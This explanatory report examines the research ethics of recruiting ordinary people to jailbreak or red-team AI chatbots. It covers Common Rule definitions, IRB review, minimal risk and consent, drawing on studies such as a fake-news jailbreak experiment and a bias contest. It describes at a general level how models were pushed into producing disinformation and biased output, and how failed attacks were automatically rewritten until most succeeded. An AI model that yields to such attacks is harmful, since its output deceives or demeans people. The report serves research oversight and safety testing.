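# Research ethics of recruiting ordinary people to attack AI safeguards

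## What these studies are and why they recruit ordinary people

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on very large collections of text to reply to almost any request. These models can draft both cover letters and fake news stories, so the companies that offer them add safeguards, measures meant to stop an AI system from giving harmful help. Examples include training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards fail, and one way to learn how is to ask people to break them. Since the early 2020s, researchers have recruited students, online workers and members of the public to do this, including many with no background in security or AI. The research ethics of the practice concerns what researchers owe to these recruits and to anyone else a successful attack might hurt.

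### Safeguards, jailbreaks and red teaming

A jailbreak is an input written to make an AI system produce what its safeguards should block. The term comes from software security, where it means getting past the restrictions a manufacturer has built into a product. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the weakness to a conflict in what developers want from a language model, which is to satisfy users' requests but also refuse some of them. A jailbreak pushes the model to comply when it should refuse. People who have never programmed can attempt one because it can be written in ordinary sentences.

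Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before others exploit them. The practice comes from the military and cybersecurity and is much older than chatbots. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes the AI version, based on 26 interviews and visits to three public events. Organisers typically gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, and invite them to make it behave in undesirable ways. The organisers then analyse the results so that developers can fix the system and test later ones. Participants nearly always attack by typing prompts. Some practitioners with a background in military or security red teaming dislike the use of the name for AI, because those teams also examine the people and routines around a system.

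The word "attack" is also ambiguous. Singh and colleagues point out that it sometimes refers to real malice and sometimes to any test under extreme conditions. Much of the ethical difficulty arises because a study participant, who has no malice, may type exactly the same words and get exactly the same answer as someone who does.

### How researchers recruit

In this report, a lay participant is a person recruited to attack safeguards who is not a security or AI professional. Lay participants are a minority among attackers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that software did the attacking in 190 of them. People carried out the attacks in the other 38, and they ranged from crowd workers to licensed professionals. Most of the exercises with a recorded size had fewer than 100 attackers.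 Twelve offered money and two offered some other reward. Sixteen let participants use any method of attack, while four imposed limits.

Lay participants are usually recruited in one of four ways. One is through a laboratory study, in which researchers recruit a modest number of people, give each the same task under a written protocol and pay a small fixed sum. In one such study, included in a review by Feffer and colleagues, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, recruited people who are targets of stereotyping. The participants spent less than an hour getting a language model to produce harmful output, and they also judged the output.

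Paid crowd work is looser, with workers picking up short tasks online and doing them alone, whenever they choose. The best-known early case is *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic that aimed to discover, measure and reduce harmful output. The researchers told several hundred workers to "make the AI behave badly". Feffer and colleagues note that the instructions suggested topics and strategies but gave no worked examples, and left the choice of harm open. Each worker therefore decided how disturbing a subject to raise, and no one could have told them beforehand exactly what they would read.

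A public contest offers prizes instead of a fixed wage and is open to anyone who qualifies. These events can grow very large, and the only exercise in the review with 1,000 or more attackers was a public competition. Contests also mix amateurs with skilled enthusiasts, and an organiser may have little idea which entrants are which.

In community workshops, people test a system at the same time, often in teams, for problems that matter to their own community. The organisers want participants to learn from the testing. Singh and colleagues see such public events as a way to educate people about living with AI systems and their failures. They also see an imbalance of power in these events, because the public may criticise a finished product but has no say while the developer is building it.

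### A running example: 92 people and one fake news story

After collecting 448 jailbreaks from online forums, Yu and colleagues ran an experiment to learn how people come to write them. The experiment is a useful example because it is small, typical and fully described.

The researchers recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth. Each participant gave their gender and age group and rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers balanced the sample so that half had rated themselves 5 or below (the "novices") and half 6 or above (the "experts"). All had used ChatGPT before. Fifty-nine were between 18 and 25, and nobody was over 45.

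An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on people at most US institutions, approved the experiment and the survey that followed it. The researchers warned participants about the content in advance and let them withdraw at any stage. They explained what a jailbreak is but showed no examples, to avoid steering what participants wrote.

All participants then tried to get the most detailed answer they could from GPT-3.5, a widely used model at the time, to the same request for help creating a believable fake news story. The idea came from news reports of an arrest in China over the use of ChatGPT to spread fake news. Half of the novices and half of the experts could also use ChatGPT to help write their attacks, which made four groups of 23. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop at any time. The researchers recorded the sessions anonymously,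 with consent, and gave each participant a $15 gift card at the end.

Yu and colleagues explain the single request as an experimental control that lets them compare participants. It also had an ethical side effect, because participants did not have to think up a harm and had no reason to ask about weapons or abuse. But a successful session still left a plausible piece of disinformation on the participant's screen.

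Annotators graded the answers on a scale from outright refusal to detailed compliance. Most novices (39 of 46) began by simply asking, and the model refused every one of those requests. Many novices did get the model to comply, but some never succeeded. Experts had more successes each and got more detailed answers. The researchers write in their abstract that users often succeeded "regardless of their expertise in LLMs", which is easy to misread as a claim that expertise made no difference.

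Having ChatGPT as an assistant made no statistically significant difference. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers can do without this help. But with only 46 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

"Expert" here means a person who claimed to know a fair amount about jailbreaking, and few participants rated themselves 8 or higher. Many of the experts were probably lay participants in the sense used above.

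In the open-ended survey afterwards, 33 of the 92 said they were astonished that a seemingly secure system could be manipulated, and 8 trusted it less as a result. Fifty-three called urgently for stronger security and regulation. These figures count only people who raised the point unprompted, so direct questions might have produced higher ones. A few people kept working on the problem, and the survey answers included two new ideas for attacks, which the researchers tested and found less effective than the known ones.

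After the sessions, the researchers reported jailbreaks to the developers and released a dataset of prompts, responses and labels. They also ran 766 failed attempts through an automated system that used a language model to rewrite them, and 729 of the rewritten versions succeeded. A novice whose attempts failed may therefore have contributed to a working attack without knowing it.

Developers have replaced GPT-3.5 several times, so its success rates can't be used to judge the systems of late 2026. The design is still relevant, and so are the questions it raises about the people who took part.

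### Why not leave it to experts?

*Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing* (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to recruit ordinary people, even if experts do better than novices and software can rewrite failed attacks by the hundred. First, non-experts now make up most chatbot users, so studying the risk in everyday use requires observing them. Second, they may approach the task differently, relying on intuition and their knowledge of social life where a specialist would think about the model's architecture.

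The evidence comes from a contest called the Bias-a-thon, which Pennsylvania State University held from 27 October to 17 November 2023. Students, staff and faculty could enter by getting biased output from any publicly available generative AI tool, and most chose ChatGPT. Each entry consisted of a screenshot of the prompt and answer, with an explanation of the bias the contestant saw. Fifty-two people submitted 75 valid prompts. Community votes and an expert panel decided the winners, who received prizes of $1,000, $750, $500 and $250.

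A screenshot shows only that a model gave an answer once, so the researchers tested the entries by running them repeatedly on nine models. They set aside nine entries, for low quality among other reasons, and counted 53 of the remaining 66, or 80 per cent, as reproducible. Where a prompt forced a choice between two options, they measured polarisation, the gap between the shares of runs in which a model chose each option, and required a gap above 0.4 on at least one model. A model that chose one option 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent would fall just short. Where a prompt asked for free text, one biased output from any one model was enough. That is a generous standard. The results show that most of the entries were more than one-off accidents, but not how often an ordinary user would meet the same bias.

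The contest turned up some new biases among many familiar ones. Penn State's own account, *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods*, quotes the organiser, Amulya Yadav, on "a completely fresh set of biases". The winning entry exposed a preference for conventional beauty, with models consistently judging a person with clear skin more trustworthy than a person with acne. This looks like something a specialist might never have thought to test. But Guo and colleagues note with regret that the reproducible biases still concerned familiar matters such as professions, crime and hiring, which researchers had been reporting for years.

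The university's headline claim that lay intuition works as well as technical methods goes beyond what the study found. Guo and colleagues compared the contestants' strategies with those in the expert literature and found that some overlapped and others were used only by the contestants. They did not give contestants and experts the same task and compare the results. Yu and colleagues came close to such a test, and the experts did better.

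The evidence better supports the narrower claim that newcomers try different things. Yu and colleagues found to their surprise that novices' successful approaches were more varied than those of experts, who tended to imitate jailbreaks already in circulation. Some novices found a kind of attack that was missing from the researchers' catalogue of 448 jailbreaks. A professional is the better choice for a developer who wants the most damaging attack possible, but professionals read the same forums and so are likely to try similar attacks.

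Still, neither sample represents ordinary people in general. Everyone in the Penn State sample had a degree, was studying for one, or worked at the university, and the nine contestants whom the researchers later interviewed included cybersecurity and computer science students. Yu and colleagues' volunteers were young and already familiar with ChatGPT. Neither study's findings can be generalized to retired people who are new to chatbots.

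### Ethics review and the people with a stake

Universities had a procedure for judging research on people long before modern chatbots. In the United States, it is based on the Belmont Report, written by a national commission that Congress set up in 1974. The report, available in full on the US Department of Health and Human Services page *Read the Belmont Report*, rests on three principles.

Respect for persons means treating people as able to make their own decisions, and protecting those who are less able to. In practice, researchers must get informed consent, which means giving people adequate information, making sure they understand it, and leaving them free to refuse. Yu and colleagues followed this principle by giving participants content warnings and letting them quit freely.

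The commission's two rules of beneficence are to do no harm and to maximize possible benefits while minimizing possible harms. Researchers have to weigh the risks, including psychological harm, against the benefits. They also have to ask whether they need human subjects at all. Software already does most of the attacking in this field, so a researcher who only wants a list of working jailbreaks would struggle to justify recruiting people. There is a good reason to recruit them when the study is about what untrained people do with a chatbot, since no program can stand in for them.

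Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission had in mind cases such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and withheld an effective treatment. It warned against choosing subjects simply because they are easy to get. That warning also applies, at far lower stakes, to online crowd workers, who are available at any hour and used to small payments, while much of the benefit goes to a company and its customers.

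HHS still treats these principles as the basis of its regulations for research on people. The central regulation is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46, subpart A), which IRBs apply when they review a study. It protects "human subjects", and not every recruited attacker meets the legal definition of that term. At Penn State, Guo and colleagues report IRB approval for the interviews with nine contestants in May 2024 but mention none for the contest itself.

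This system was designed to protect participants, who have the most immediate stake. They may read something vile or come away with a new skill. In a contest, they may also have an audience. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (2024), an earlier version of the Penn State paper, reports that contestants had to post their entries in a shared channel, where the other contestants could see their attempts to provoke bigotry.

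These studies find faults cheaply for the system's developer but may also bring it bad publicity. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics*, many developers are cautiously coming to see public feedback as necessary for their systems to work well. A developer that holds this view may still not have agreed to a given test.

People outside these studies also have a stake in them, though nobody asked for their consent. They include anyone a fake news story would deceive if it left the laboratory, the groups that biased output demeans, and readers of the published paper. The paper will be useful both to readers who build safeguards and to those who want to get past them.

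## Who counts as a research subject

The Common Rule protects a person only if they are a human subject of research. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines both "research" and "human subject". The definitions grew out of abuses in medical and behavioural research, where it was usually obvious who was running the study and who was taking part. It is often not obvious when people are recruited to attack AI safeguards.

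### What makes an activity research

Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", and it can include testing and evaluation. The definition depends on the purpose of the work, so publication matters only as evidence of that purpose. A company that pays people to attack its chatbot, fixes what they find and tells nobody has mostly learned about one product. It is doing research if it sets out to learn how safeguards fail in general.

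Some researchers argue that collecting data only to train or check an algorithm does not meet the definition of research. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, which advises the US health secretary, considered this argument in *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022). The committee accepted it only for an algorithm that will never be used beyond its original dataset. It compared a tool meant for wider use to a new diagnostic test, which needs the same oversight as other research. By that reasoning, collecting attacks to train a filter for millions of users is research.

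The rule also excludes some activities by name, including journalism about particular individuals and authorised operations in support of defence or intelligence. A reporter who profiles a jailbreaker is therefore not doing research under the rule, and a defence agency might be able to run a red-teaming exercise as an excluded operation.

### The "about whom" test

A human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. One way to do this is to communicate with the person or intervene, for example by changing their surroundings for the study, and then use, study or analyze the resulting information. In their fake news experiment, Yu and colleagues communicated with participants by questioning them and intervened by giving half of them ChatGPT as an assistant.

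Someone is a research subject, even without any contact with the investigator, if the investigator obtains or generates identifiable private information about them. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording it or would make it public, and identifiable if the investigator can readily tell whose it is. A researcher who reads named users' private chat logs to see who attacks a safeguard is studying human subjects. Copying jailbreaks from a public forum probably doesn't make the posters research subjects, because their posts were never private.

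Most difficult cases depend on the words "about whom", because information can come from a person without being about that person. Someone can be a subject even if the study has no special interest in them as an individual. Patients in a drug trial, for example, are subjects even though the trial measures them to learn about everyone with the disease.

Yu and colleagues compared novices with experts, so their data was about people. If they had instead kept only the text of the attacks, to learn which ones GPT-3.5 resisted, then on a strict reading the data would be about GPT-3.5 and none of the 92 participants would be a human subject. Yet each participant would have spent the session in the same way and seen the same fake news story. The test for who is a human subject depends on what the researcher wants to know, which may have little to do with the risk to the participant.

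Universities disagree about how strictly to define a human subject. *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) compares the policies of several colleges. Whittier College tells researchers that interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, might not involve human subjects. Loyola University considers only whether the researcher will make the data public and whether the methods involve interacting with participants or using private information about them. A published study of people's attack prompts would need review at Loyola but might not at Whittier.

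SACHRP doubted that anyone should apply the "about whom" condition so finely. It considered a researcher who collects pictures of faces from websites to study faces in general, and asked whether each picture is "about" the person in it. The committee concluded that the regulation was never meant to raise this question, and that answering it would complicate decisions for no good reason. It noted that the same question could be asked about laboratory samples used to establish normal ranges, where the condition still applies.

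This advice weakens the strict reading but doesn't overturn it. SACHRP was addressing identifiable private information, while an attack study may hold only prompts with no names attached. SACHRP is also an advisory committee, so it can't change the rule. Kaushik and colleagues want the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) to issue precise guidance on what "about" means.

### Workers or subjects

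Kaushik and colleagues were writing about machine-learning crowdworkers in general, most of whom do non-adversarial work such as labelling text or pictures. Some are clearly human subjects because researchers analyse their behaviour. In one experiment, similar to a jailbreak study but milder, researchers asked one group of workers to write questions about a passage and another to write questions that a model would get wrong, then studied how each task affected the workers' behaviour.

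Labelling is harder to classify. Researchers have often labelled small datasets themselves, and Kaushik and colleagues argue that the nature of a task can't depend on who performs it. A researcher and a crowdworker who label the same pictures must therefore both be subjects or both be part of the research team. They say it would be absurd to call both of them subjects, because scientists constantly supply one another with information for their research, so every member of every team would also be a human subject. They conclude that crowdworkers doing such tasks add to the team's labour and are not subjects.

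The argument extends to some attack studies. In a 2020 study, Xu and others asked crowdworkers to draw unsafe replies from a chatbot and used the results to build safer models. The researchers could have written those attacks themselves. Kaushik and colleagues think the workers may not have been human subjects, although they list the study among those with "less benign" interactions.

But the argument fails when a study recruits people because they are untrained. A researcher who knows how language models work can't stand in for them, so the two are not doing the same task. The study needs data about what untrained users do, which is a strong reason to treat them as human subjects.

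### Splitting one study into two

Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team could pay crowdworkers to attack a chatbot, study only the chatbot's replies, and release the prompts with an anonymous number for each worker. Another team could then download the prompts and study the workers, perhaps to see who uses racial insults and who gives up early. The first team may not need review because it doesn't analyse the workers, and the second may not because it never interacts with them and can't identify them. A single team that did all of this would need review.

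Something close to this has happened with harmless data. Several teams released question-and-answer datasets with anonymised worker identifiers. Geva and colleagues later used such data to test whether models trained on some workers' writing performed well on other workers' writing, and to predict which worker had written each example. This can happen without anyone intending an evasion, because machine-learning researchers often think of their questions after the data exists. Attack data could reveal more about the workers. Xu and colleagues also produced a classification of offensive language, and Kaushik and colleagues note that later researchers could use it to infer which workers were inclined to be offensive, and in what ways.

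Anonymity limits the damage if sensitive details come out, but it doesn't ensure that the people who collected the data treated the workers properly, which is part of what a review board is supposed to check.

The paper proposes adding the word "releases" to the definition, so that it covers an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" information obtained through contact. A team planning to publish data that could answer questions about its workers would then need approval before collecting it. A team could still divide its work into two protocols and anonymise the data in between. For this case, the paper suggests that boards review linked studies as a portfolio. That would require researchers to predict their future questions, which many of them don't do.

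OHRP has not taken up the proposal. The 2018 version of the rule was still current in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). The report lists as an open issue whether the rule should cover the reuse of identifiable private information to develop AI. OHRP lost its director, Molly Klote, in July 2025. She had arranged funding for a new staff member to study parts of the 2018 rule, according to Defino's *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule* (2025). If Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026) is right about a proposal that HHS is preparing, the next revision may loosen the rule.

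### How often papers mention review

AI papers seldom mention ethics review. Shmueli and colleagues examined 703 papers that used crowdsourcing, from the leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020. Only 14, about 2 per cent, described IRB review or an exemption, according to a summary by Kaushik and colleagues.

*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) covered a wider field. McKee, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used a language model to label 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI (2021 to 2023) and NeurIPS (2021 and 2022). The model identified 838 papers that used new data collected from people. The table gives the share of those papers that reported each practice.

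| Conference | Ethical review | Informed consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 53.6% | 43.8% | 33.6% |
| AAAI | 9.9% | 2.6% | 19.5% |
| Both | 25.8% | 17.5% | 24.6% |

The gap between the conferences suggests that each conference's customs matter a great deal. NeurIPS had introduced a checklist for authors by 2021, which may explain part of the gap.

These figures describe what papers report, and a team may have obtained consent without saying so. McKee calls the survey exploratory and removed a few false positives after spot checks. McKee counts anyone who contributes information to researchers as a participant, including people who label data, while Kaushik and colleagues would class many of those people as workers. A paper that mentions no review may have broken the rule, followed it without saying so, or had no human subjects in the legal sense. The surveys can't distinguish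 these cases, and neither looked at attack studies in particular. They do show that a reader usually can't tell from an AI paper whether anyone reviewed the treatment of the people in it.

### Exempt studies and who decides

Even a study that clearly has human subjects may be exempt from most of the Common Rule. The exemption most relevant here covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The researchers must also meet one of three privacy conditions. They can record the answers so nobody can readily identify the participants, or show that disclosing the answers would not reasonably expose participants to legal trouble or damage their finances, prospects or reputation. If they can do neither, they can ask an IRB for a limited review of the privacy arrangements.

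HHS gives playing an online game as an example of a benign intervention, and many attack studies resemble such games. But the intervention must also be brief and harmless, and the investigator must have "no reason to think the subjects will find the interventions offensive or embarrassing". Researchers who warn participants about disturbing content will find that hard to claim. An interview or survey is often exempt by itself, but Ohio State University tells its researchers that a project mixing exempt and non-exempt activities can't be exempt.

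Kaushik and colleagues write that only an IRB can declare a study exempt, which is stricter than the federal position. HHS says in its FAQ that the regulations don't specify who decides and don't require a second person to be involved. It recommends against letting investigators decide alone, because they have a conflict of interest, but would accept a well-designed checklist that lets a researcher file the form and start work at once. The FAQ cites section numbers from before the 2018 revision, but the revised regulations require IRB involvement only for exemptions that depend on a limited review.

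Universities tend not to let researchers decide for themselves whether a study counts as human subjects research. At Purdue University, the research protection office, the IRB or people they designate make the decision, though the university also allows for decision trees that investigators complete themselves. Ohio State typically takes about three weeks to give an answer.

SACHRP was uneasy about how much AI research qualifies for exemptions written before such research was common. It worried most about the reuse of existing data, which is often exempt if the data is public or the researcher can't readily identify anyone. The committee described much AI research as "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of participants.

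### Companies outside the rule

The Common Rule applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and to institutions that have agreed to follow it. An AI company that funds its own study of how people break its chatbot may need no review. If it repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment and published the results, its participants would meet the definition of human subjects, but the rule would not protect them. State and foreign laws still may, because the Common Rule leaves those laws in place.

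Some companies have set up their own review. McKee lists an ethics programme at Microsoft Research, set up in 2013, and a review committee at Google DeepMind, set up in 2019. These bodies may do careful work, but the company chooses their members. An IRB under the Common Rule needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members cannot review a project in which they have a conflicting interest.

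Companies testing advanced models may ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements. McKee warns that these agreements may scare participants out of reporting harm even when they allow it, because the language is hard to follow and participants may fear losing their pay.

### Four cases

A researcher communicates with a paid crowdworker and uses what the worker writes, so the only doubt is whether the research is about the worker (the "about whom" test). Workers are human subjects if the team compares how they attack under different instructions, but probably not if it just wants prompts to train a filter. The researcher will have some information about them either way, such as payment details, but this doesn't make them subjects unless it is part of the research. A worker who reads only the task description may not be able to tell whether they are a subject.

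The Bias-a-thon, a contest at Penn State, produced information about both models and people. Testing the entries produced the information about models, and later interviews, which had IRB approval, produced the information about people. Guo and colleagues' comparison of contestants' strategies with those in the expert literature is harder to classify. A strategy is a property of the prompt, but it also shows how somebody thinks, so two boards could reasonably disagree about it. Contestants who post their entries in a shared channel are in a weaker legal position. They can hardly expect the entries to stay private, so they lose one route to protection just when more people can see what they wrote.

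In *Hacc-Man*, Valentim, Falk and Inie (2024) describe a game they built in Denmark and offered online and in a 1980s-style arcade cabinet. Players choose a chatbot opponent and try to make it break its instructions. They first create an account and give their age, gender and experience with language models. They must also agree to the release of their anonymous data for research.

Two of the game's three aims are educational. The third is to study how players solve problems creatively, so the data are about people. The educational aims don't change this, because under the Common Rule a programme with another purpose can include research. The player at the arcade machine is therefore the clearest human subject of these four people, although the player may also be the least likely of them to feel like a research subject.

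The Common Rule's exemption for benign interventions might cover the game, since the data is anonymous and players agree in advance. But the exemption applies only to adults, and the game is open to everyone. Valentim and colleagues mention no minimum age or ethics review. The project is Danish, so the Common Rule would apply only if the US federal government were involved.

Bug-bounty hunters look for flaws in a company's systems and report them for a reward. The company normally wants to repair its product, which is not research in the legal sense, and the reports are about the product, so the hunter is closer to an investigator than to a subject. Hunters would become subjects if a university surveyed them about their motives, because the answers would be about them, although such a survey might well be exempt. If the company ran the same survey with its own money, the hunters would still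 be subjects in substance, but the rule would not cover them.

### Labour standards or ethics review

Kaushik and colleagues want labour and workplace-safety rules to protect workers who fall outside the definition. They point out that employers, like researchers, hold sensitive information and can put people at risk. McKee would rather count crowdworkers as research participants, because the resulting oversight could protect their wellbeing.

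Labour standards clearly address pay better than research ethics rules do. McKee cites a study that found median earnings of $2 an hour on one popular platform. The Common Rule doesn't make fair wages a condition of approving a study, and research ethicists have traditionally worried that too much money will tempt people into risks they would otherwise refuse. Labour law can also apply to companies without federal funding and to work that doesn't count as research. It could take account of all the work done by someone who attacks chatbots for five clients in a month, whereas an IRB reviews one study at a time.

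An advantage of ethics review is that a board can insist on changes before anyone reads a disturbing reply. It can also require that people know the risks and remain free to stop. A worker can stop too, but may lose the fee. Labour protections also depend on employment status. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that employees and independent contractors may have different protections for identical work, and online platforms commonly treat their workers as contractors.

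The case for labour standards is strongest for people who attack chatbots for a living, provided that the law treats them as employees. Those standards offer almost nothing to contest entrants or Hacc-Man players, who have no employer. Without ethics review, these people usually have only the protections the organiser chooses to promise. A university can close part of this gap by following Loyola's broad reading and reviewing any study that recruits people to attack a safeguard, whatever the data is about. If Ohio State's three weeks are typical, that is a small delay to accept for a study with real people in it. A university's policy would not cover a company that runs its own contest with its own money.

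## How a review board weighs risk and consent

When an attack study has human subjects and no exemption applies, a review board can approve it, reject it or demand changes. The Common Rule lists what the board must find before approving a study. *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the government's continuously updated online eCFR, gives the list as it stood in June 2026. A study has to satisfy every item, so valuable results can't make up for careless recruitment.

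### The approval criteria

The researchers must minimise the risks to subjects by using a sound design and exposing nobody to risk unnecessarily. If ten successful attacks per person would answer the question, the team has no reason to ask for fifty. A study too small to answer its question also exposes its participants to unnecessary risk.

The remaining risks must be reasonable relative to any benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge gained. People who attack a chatbot for an hour gain little apart from their pay, so the case for most attack studies depends on the knowledge they produce. Learning how untrained people persist after a refusal is more important than finding more faults in a model that its developer is about to retire. The board must not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the findings, which mainly affect people outside the study.

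Researchers must select subjects equitably. The rule directs boards to take particular care over people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners and people with economic or educational disadvantages. Some online crowdworkers fit that description. If some participants are likely to be vulnerable in this way, the study must include additional safeguards for them.

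Researchers must also seek informed consent and document it. Where appropriate, they must plan how to protect privacy and monitor the data to keep subjects safe. In an attack study, monitoring could mean someone reads the chatbot's replies as they arrive and can end a session.

### Minimal risk, and whose daily life sets it

How a board treats a study depends largely on whether it classes the study as minimal risk. Under the Common Rule, a study is minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than what people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. If a minimal-risk study also belongs to a category on a federal list, one experienced reviewer can approve it without a board meeting, but only the full board can reject it. For minimal-risk studies, the board may also waive signed consent forms and, under further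 conditions, consent itself, as in some phishing experiments. In Canada, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)* similarly has boards match their scrutiny to the level of risk.

The definition does not specify whose daily life counts. CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* calls the concept appealing but hard to define, and lists this among the points that need clarifying. On a relative reading, a study's risks are compared with those of the subjects' own lives. Researchers could then show violent material to professional content moderators, who see it all day at work, and still call the risk minimal.

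Official opinion mostly favours an absolute reading, which uses the general population as the reference. The University of Washington's *minimal risk* adopts this reading as policy and notes that the Defense Department requires it, excluding the dangers of risky jobs and pursuits. Relias Media's *National Bioethics Advisory Commission Recommendations on Research Involving Human Participants* reports that the commission also recommended it.

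The federal advisory committee SACHRP keeps the threshold for minimal risk fixed, even when participants' daily lives are dangerous. In one of seven worked cases that HHS publishes, a team wants to run focus groups about relief aid in South Asian villages after a tsunami and years of civil unrest. Villagers who complain about local authorities could be put in danger, but they already live with hunger and violence. If the threshold were based on the risks they already face, almost any study would count as minimal risk. SACHRP therefore applies the fixed threshold and finds that this study exceeds it.

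ACRP (2016), an association of clinical research professionals, objected to a similar standard for medical research. It argued that seriously ill people don't make decisions as a healthy person would, and that judging them by a healthy person's life seems to conflict with respect for their autonomy. But a board can approve a study of greater than minimal risk, and a content moderator who wants to take part still can. The objection would be strong if crossing the threshold stopped a study, but it mainly determines how closely the board looks, and closer scrutiny does little to limit a willing adult's choices.

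The threshold for minimal risk is the same for everyone, but the same procedure can be riskier for some people than for others. SACHRP judges an hour-long interview about end-of-life decisions to be minimal risk for members of a support group for the terminally ill, who have thought about the subject at length. The same interview might exceed minimal risk for people with a new diagnosis. But experience doesn't always help. Leukaemia patients who have had several bone marrow biopsies feel no less pain at the next one. A board considering content moderators as participants would need data on whether their past exposure to vile text reduces the harm of further exposure.

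### Harmful text that anyone can find online

A research team can't show that its study adds nothing to daily life just by pointing out that participants could find the same material with a search engine, because people don't ordinarily encounter everything they could find. Most internet users come across a misleading news story in an ordinary week, but far fewer read detailed encouragement to self-harm, even though it may be only a few clicks away. An attack session can also expose a participant to more abuse in an hour than they would otherwise see in months.

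The opposite mistake is to treat any alarming topic as a high risk to the reader. The definition compares a study's harm and discomfort with those of everyday life, whatever the subject matter. In the University of Portland's *Minimal Risk*, part of the test is whether participants will feel more stress than they do in everyday life. A dry page of dangerous chemistry is rarer than a racial insult but will probably upset fewer people.

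Some harmful text therefore falls within minimal risk, particularly if it is mild, brief and not aimed at the person reading it. The board should estimate how strongly participants may react, how many of them will, and for how long. Whether the same text can be found with a search engine is more relevant to what outsiders could gain from a successful attack than to the risk to participants.

### What boards have written

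Published accounts of a review board's reasoning tend to be short. *Beyond the Prompt* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a security paper on a new jailbreak, has one of the fuller ones. Three members of the research team rated how harmful the models' answers were, and a board approved this work under a process the authors compare to exempt review in the United States. The board found no more than minimal risk because the raters were "healthy adults, fully informed, and free to withdraw at any time".

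None of those reasons concerns the text the raters had to read. Fully informing people makes it fair to ask them to take a risk, and it may lead sensitive people to decline, but everyone who agrees will still read the same answers. Raters who are free to withdraw can limit how much they read, but they will already have read the answer that made them want to stop, and a member of the team may find it harder to quit than a stranger would. Liu and colleagues mention no health screening in their account of the review. If these three conditions were enough, almost any study of consenting, healthy adults would be minimal risk, however disturbing its material.

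The team had better evidence available. It used a small sample of answers from a single model and named discomfort or distress as the main foreseeable risk. Those facts bear directly on the probability and magnitude of harm, but they apply to people who rate answers. Lay participants who write the attacks may also lose an account or leave an embarrassing record.

Other papers give only the board's decision. The NeurIPS checklist includes a question on whether a paper describes the risks to participants, the disclosure of those risks and any ethics approval. *Value Entanglement* (2026) answers that the board at UC Irvine deemed the research minimal risk and that the consent form disclosed all the risks, which "are minimal". *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), on people competing with AI in cyber defence, reports expedited review at Rutgers University, also on the ground of minimal risk. *When Empathy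 Misses the Goal* (2026) gives more detail, explaining that its participants scored AI advice on fictional problems.

*MemArena* (2026) had three unpaid annotators label a model's answers about simulated data, judged the foreseeable risk minimal and sought no review. The paper still answers "Yes" to the checklist question, which is literally correct because the question is whether the paper describes these matters. None of these four studies asked people to attack safeguards, and their low-risk tasks may need little explanation. If an attack study copied their wording, readers couldn't check its judgement of risk.

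The regulation does little to encourage reviewers to give fuller reasons. A reviewer working alone must record a rationale for deciding that a study on the federal list exceeds minimal risk, but not for deciding that the risk is minimal. A useful finding for an attack study would state what kind of text participants will see and roughly how much, who might react badly, and what the team will do if somebody does.

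### One protocol, four kinds of content

A hypothetical university team recruits 80 adults online. Each participant works alone for an hour and tries to make a commercial chatbot produce one kind of content, which is the only part of the study that varies. The team supplies the accounts with the developer's permission, records prompts and replies, and pays everyone a flat $20.

**Fake news.** A study that asks participants to obtain a fake news story is close to the experiment by Yu and colleagues, which a board approved. The story is unlikely to distress the participant, and the team can reduce the remaining risk by setting it in an invented town with invented people, so that a leaked copy defames nobody. Developers could learn how novices respond to refusals, a benefit that reasonably justifies the small risk. Nearly any adult could take part, and the consent form can be short. The board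 could easily defend a finding of minimal risk.

The risk of collecting hate speech depends on who reads it. One participant may spend the hour collecting insults against their own ethnic group, while another reads the same insults with little more than distaste. SACHRP considered a similar problem with an exercise test that might be minimal risk for trained young athletes but not for people over 65 with cardiac risk factors, and it classed the whole study by the risk to the older group. A board that followed this approach would class the hate speech study by the participant at greater risk, not by an average of the two.

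Excluding people from the groups that the attacks target would lower the distress but make selection less fair. It would also lose participants who may recognise slurs and stereotypes that others miss. The researchers at KAIST recruited targets of stereotyping for their study. A better protocol would let each person choose which groups to avoid in their tasks, and skip any task without losing pay.

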